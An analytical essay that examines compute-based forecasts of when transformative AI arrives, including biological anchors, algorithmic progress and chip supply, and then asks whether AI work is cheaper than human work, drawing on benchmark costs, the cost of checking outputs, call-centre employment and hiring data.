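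Crox based the lower requirement on current AI rather than the brain. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, and used Davidson's gap to work out how much more was needed. This is a better anchor because researchers can check it against new systems. But the 2.5% is a judgement, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Davidson also derived the size of the gap partly from comparisons of animal brains.

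Later forecasts have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In early 2026, its forecasters found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

### Whether biology can set the threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole method in 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, is not a useful guide to how much an AI will need, because an AI would use computation in a completely different way and its needs depend on which algorithms researchers know. He expected somebody to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that assuming a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not account for this. He thought that if the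 existing approach could produce powerful AI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one sooner.

He also cited "Platt's law", the old joke that forecasters always put powerful AI about 30 years away. The forecasts here fit it loosely. Moravec's first date was 22 years ahead and his second was 41, Kurzweil's was about 30, and Cotra's was 32.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with earlier forecasts of this type did little to undermine it. He had a stake in the report because his foundation had commissioned it. His separate defence, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argued that the method is valuable because it sets limits. If training on the scale of evolution would certainly be enough to produce powerful AI, the year somebody can afford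 it is an upper bound on the arrival date, however wasteful the method.

The bound is weaker than it looks because rerunning evolution would take more than compute, as Jennifer Lin objected in a prize-winning review of Cotra's report. Researchers would also have to define a set of possible designs that includes a successful one and that a computer could search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. Moravec's forecast had a similar problem, since hardware became cheap enough before researchers knew how to build the machine he predicted.

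The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism. He argued that Cotra's long calculation mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, because almost any amount of compute eventually becomes affordable if its price keeps falling. He added that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition. One defender replied that the model was meant to be sensitive to hardware, because Cotra had spread her estimate of the compute required over some 20 orders of magnitude. Every additional three orders of magnitude of compute should therefore raise the probability of meeting the requirement by roughly 3/20.

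Alexander concluded that Nostalgebraist was right that the whole forecast depended on one or two inputs, but had mainly criticised the wrong one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified more of the problem in advance. He predicted faster algorithmic progress and criticised Cotra for entering the main growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. In the 3.6-fold example above, letting algorithms improve by anything from 30% to 200% a year, with nothing else changed, would have given a wait of anywhere from about 13 to about 22 years. Her published model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the one many forecasters now consider most likely.

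Alexander's review restarted the argument in early 2026. He wrote that Yudkowsky's paradigm shift had not come and that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changed the answer. In February a LessWrong user disagreed. Multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically gives an answer within a factor of five of the truth, because some of the errors offset each other. But this works only if each guess is roughly right. The critic argued that averaging sensible estimates with one based on nematodes should make readers doubt the sensible ones too.

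That objection is a fair criticism of the method but matters less for the forecast date. Using the long horizon instead of the medium one raises the compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which adds four and a half years at 3.6-fold annual growth and two and a half at 10.7-fold. But Crox's revision changed the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, so Alexander's belief that the anchors were about right is hard to confirm.

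They also disagreed about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use much more compute to run. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, and dated the acceleration to April 2024. Alexander considered this change in the trend too small to explain Cotra's error. His critic thought it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because it raised ability without a matching rise in training compute. Another commenter estimated that reasoning models had given about two extra years of progress, but doubted that this could continue, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

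Some readers suspected that Cotra had chosen the date first and the inputs afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, recalled getting a median of about 2030 when he adjusted her spreadsheet to his beliefs at the time. One critic asked how a method could be useful if it could give 2030 as easily as 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round. Another reader noticed that Cotra's move to 2040 in 2022 followed the general mood, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation, not to new events. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to pick a convenient number.

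Outsiders can't settle this, but anyone who forecast in 2020 that transformative AI would arrive within about ten years probably risked the same kind of ridicule that Gambhir described for energy experts.

### A requirement that keeps falling

Estimates of algorithmic progress have kept rising since Crox's review. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models and tests from different years on a single scale, from which Epoch AI calculated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an annual reduction of 16- to 60-fold for 2023–2025. The table shows how long closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take at each rate if physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year.

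| Estimate | Yearly algorithmic gain | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's assumption | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 |
| Initial training of AI models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 11.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 9 |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 7 |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 5 |

These studies measure different things. The MIRI figure measures how quickly somebody can match an existing model with less compute, which is easier than reaching a capability for the first time. A critic pointed out that the figure also depends heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do, so any later model of similar ability looks extremely efficient by comparison. The sixfold estimate is a safer guide to progress at the frontier.

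Algorithmic progress this fast weakens the link between the price of compute and the date of powerful AI. In the older forecasts, the threshold for parity usually stood still or moved away from the new technology, as it did when the cost of shale oil rose along with the price of crude. For AI, if the sixfold estimate is right, the compute required has been falling faster than the compute a given budget buys has been rising, so a forecast based only on chip prices would have missed most of the progress towards the threshold.

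Chip prices themselves have been fairly predictable. Price-performance has improved by 35–60% a year, depending on the years measured, compared with the 32% Cotra assumed. Supply has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second quarter. The total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful than three months earlier. Most of the increase came from buying more chips, which buyers can do only within their budgets.

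Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, which for the United States is now about $300 billion. If the largest run cost $400 million in early 2025 and the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the cap in about 2032. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. Growth in solar installations slowed similarly, from 55% a year to under 20%, as the market became large.

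Algorithmic progress might slow without that spending. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled research as needing compute, since researchers run experiments to find better methods. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, alongside compute. In their model, slower growth in compute slows the growth in task length proportionally.

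Any forecast date beyond the early 2030s is sensitive to whether algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way. If growth in physical compute slows from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 16 years to close instead of 11.7. If algorithmic progress also halves on that scale, the gap takes 23 years to close, slightly longer than it would at the growth rate Cotra and Davidson assumed. Davidson's feedback could offset the slowdown if AI takes over enough of the research, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model progress cannot speed up through software alone.

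## Is AI work cheaper than human work, and does that decide its use?

Forecasts based on training compute try to predict when a machine that nobody has built will arrive. Employers ask whether an existing model can do a task for less than they pay a person. This is now the most common cost-parity threshold for AI, and it usually comes with a claim that employers will adopt the model once it is cheaper. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). On many tasks the model's price is already a hundredth of the wage or less. Employment has changed much less than that ratio would suggest, mostly because the model's price is now a small part of what the work costs.

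### The break-even bakery

Earlier researchers had listed the tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning that software might be able to do them. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made the first careful estimate of which of those tasks firms would save money by automating. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were the best understood.

From almost 20,000 tasks in a U.S. government database of occupations, the researchers chose 420 that depend on looking at something, such as inspecting items for damage. They surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost over five years. They put engineering alone at $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. They counted a task as worth automating if the system would cost less than the pay it replaced.

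Their example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system costs. At those salaries, a firm would need about 220 bakers to cover the engineering costs. It would still need about 55 to break even on a bare-bones system with free data and computing, which would cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. These break-even firm sizes are like the reaper's break-even acreage.

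Across the economy, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to tasks worth automating. The bare-bones assumptions raised that share to 49%. Assuming instead that a system was twice as valuable as the worker it replaced raised it to 30%. Computing cost about 40 cents an hour in the model, and varying that price barely changed the result. Most tasks stayed with people because too few workers in any one firm did them to make automation worthwhile.

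This estimate is out of date because it describes systems that a firm trains for a single task, and general-purpose models need much less custom engineering. Yet *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a newer study of vision tasks, estimates that individual firms could cost-effectively automate work accounting for only about 11% of exposed pay. It counts only the visual part of each task, which may be one reason the figure is lower.

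### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The other rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest falls came in the latest year of data, so they may not last. Even the slowest rate is an 89% drop each year, much steeper than the decline in the cost of sequencing a genome in the decade when it fell fastest.

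Other measures show slower declines. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), cites a study in which the cost of obtaining a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or just under threefold a year.

The bill for a task can rise while all these prices fall. Buyers tend to want the newest model, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came only from more expensive models. Models also use far more tokens than they used to. A chatbot might answer a question in 1,000 tokens. An agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools such as web search, rereads its notes and results at every step. If the price per token falls to a third and the agent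 uses 700 times as many tokens as the chatbot, the bill rises more than 200-fold.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows what agents now cost on difficult work. It tested five agents with web access on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for one problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality much longer. The last two columns below are calculated from the costs and scores reported in the paper.

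| Model | Tokens used (millions) | Solved, of 50 | Average price per million tokens | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 49 | $3.11 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 211 | 46 | $1.14 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 607 | 34 | $0.16 | $2.79 |
| GLM 5.3 | 972 | 21 | $0.32 | $14.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,026 | 27 | $0.04 | $1.39 |

Astra's tokens cost 85 times as much as DeepSeek's, but each problem DeepSeek solved cost only about 40% less, because it used 27 times as many tokens and failed nearly half the problems. If someone can identify the wrong answers, and an expert who costs $100 an hour takes eight hours to redo each one, completing the whole set costs about $900 with Astra and $18,400 with DeepSeek.

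Published costs per task also depend on the accounting, as the cost of a genome did. Several groups report their systems' cost per problem on PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems that each require a formal proof. *h1* (2026) warns that some divide the total bill by all the problems, while others count only the cost of those solved. Developers may also pay different prices for the same work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a cost of less than $5 per problem on a flat-rate subscription, for work that would have cost about $29 at metered prices.

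### What checking costs

Astra's average bill of $2.33 per physics problem, including the one it failed, is about 340 times less than the $800 an expert would charge for a day at $100 an hour. A physicist who wants to rely on the answer has to pay for more than the model, however:

cost with AI = m + w × c + f × w × h + e × D

Here m is the model's price, w is the expert's hourly wage, c is the hours spent checking, and h is the hours the task takes by hand. The expert rejects a share f of the answers and redoes those tasks. A share e of the answers is wrong but nobody notices, and each of those errors costs D.

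Suppose an unnoticed error costs $5,000 and an expert working alone makes one in 2% of tasks.

| Way of working | Model | Checking | Expert does the task | Unnoticed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $0 | $0 | $800 | $100 | $900 |
| Model, 1 hour of checking, 2% rejected | $2 | $100 | $16 | $100 | $218 |
| Model, 4 hours of checking, 20% rejected | $2 | $400 | $160 | $100 | $662 |
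| Model, 6 hours of checking, 30% rejected | $2 | $600 | $240 | $100 | $942 |
| Model, no checking, 22% wrong | $2 | $0 | $0 | $1,100 | $1,102 |

In the last two rows, using the model costs more than using the expert, and making the model free would save only $2. Even in the best case, checking the model's work costs over 40 times as much as running it.

If unnoticed errors are equally common either way, the model is worth using when

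m / (w × h) + c / h < 1 − f

For the physics problems, the first term is 0.3%, small enough to ignore. Without it, the wage cancels out too, and the comparison is between the share of the task's time spent on checking and the share of answers that pass. A further fall in the model's price would therefore change almost nothing.

Checking answers can be difficult. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. They also had reference answers to compare with, which a physicist working on a new problem would not have. Checking research answers would therefore probably take more than an hour, although a second model working independently could reduce the time.

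Some work is much cheaper to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so checking the proofs that systems produce on PutnamBench takes almost no human time. Software can also be cheap to check if it already has good automated tests.

In 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent into Rust, a faster programming language. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove the project while colleagues reviewed the work and built the code that connects it to other products. Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

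The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives a rough human comparison. The software company Sentry's 2021 conversion of 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript took around ten engineers a year and a half and cost an estimated $2–4 million. At the newsletter's figure of $300,000 a year per engineer, Toub's 14.5 weeks cost about $84,000, which brings the GitHub project to about $200,000, not counting his colleagues' time. The two jobs were different, and GitHub sells the tool it used, but neither point is enough to account for a gap this large.

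GitHub relied on automated tests and human review, and added the new code in 128 separate changes, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). No human read all 800,000 lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours, or about $300,000 of an engineer's time, two and a half times the token bill.

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Nobody lost work to the project, because GitHub would not otherwise have paid for it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, although programmers had long considered rewriting from scratch a serious mistake. Cheaper work can therefore greatly increase the use of AI without replacing the people whose work costs more.

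### When no price is low enough

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, helps show whether price or quality limits the use of AI. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

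With a success rate of 2.5%, a free model saves money only if checking takes less than 2.5% of the time the project would take by hand. For a ten-hour project, that is 15 minutes. At 41.3%, the limit is just over four hours, which is enough to check most kinds of work. No fall in token prices could have raised the limit in this way. In 2025, AI had to reach a quality threshold before it could be used for most freelance work. A forecaster who compared the model's bill with the freelancer's fee would have concluded that AI had passed parity long before anyone could use it for the job.

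The 41.3% is an average over all the projects, and agents probably succeed much more often at some kinds than at others. A client who knows which kinds those are can use agents for them and hire people for the rest, so adoption may spread one type of project at a time.

### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first places where a low price decides whether AI is used, because calls are short and very numerous and a wrong answer usually does little harm. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put worldwide headcount in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters but in none of the 62 before them, and the latest fall was the steepest.

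AI is a plausible cause of the decline, which started in high-income countries, where a model saves the most in wages, and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount tracked other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

But the fall is small. Official figures put it at 3.7% since 2023, from 2,859,000 American customer service representatives to 2,753,000. The consulting firm WDGC, writing in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), thinks the real fall is closer to 10%. The magazine puts yearly staff turnover in American contact centres at 30–45%, so an employer who stopped hiring would lose about a third of the staff within a year without dismissing anyone. Even if the fall is 10%, employers have replaced most of the people who left.

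Employment in call centres and related businesses is still rising in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call-centre work. The industry's association counted 1.68 million workers, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). That was about 60,000 more than a year earlier (*AI was supposed to kill this industry*, The Straits Times, 2026). The association has an interest in good news, and its total includes back-office work that Revelio Labs would count elsewhere. Its figures and Revelio's could both be right if companies are moving work from expensive countries to cheap ones while AI reduces the total. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that American firms are still hiring abroad.

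The decline in rich countries is harder to interpret because offshoring would have started it even without AI. Offshoring also means that a chatbot has to compete with an agent in Manila, so the threshold price is lower than American wages suggest. In the Straits Times opinion column, the economist JC Punongbayan adds that industry totals cannot isolate AI's effect, because hiring might have been stronger without it. He cites a 2025 study which found that AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a centre would need 13% fewer workers to handle the same number of issues, but lower costs may also bring in more clients.

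Altman's forecast gave no date, so it is too vague to score. The industry itself forecast job growth but was too optimistic. It had aimed for 2.5 million workers across all Philippine outsourcing by 2028, up from about 1.9 million in 2025, and has cut its best case to 2.14 million.

### Fewer hires

Usage and employment have also moved at very different speeds in the wider economy. Surveys cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that 46% of the American adults surveyed used language models at work by mid-2025. Using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations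 where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

The Straits Times reports that a later Stanford study, using payroll data through June 2026, again found young workers in exposed jobs falling behind, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers call their results early and descriptive. In the same month, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier trend implied, and suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring. If so, they would be slow to show up in unemployment figures.

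These studies measure exposure to AI, not cost, so they cannot show that cost parity caused the drop in hiring. Exposed work may not be profitable to automate, and Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate less than a quarter of it in computer vision. Rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring could also have hurt young applicants, though controls for each firm's circumstances remove part of that effect.

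One reason beginners might be affected first is that senior staff already review their work, so the employer pays for checking whether a person or a model does the task. The cost of checking then cancels out of the comparison. In the worked example, six hours of checking made the model more expensive than an expert working alone, at $942 against $900. If the person doing the task also needed six hours of supervision, the human cost would rise to $1,500, well above the model's $942. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That forecast is specific enough to test in 2030.
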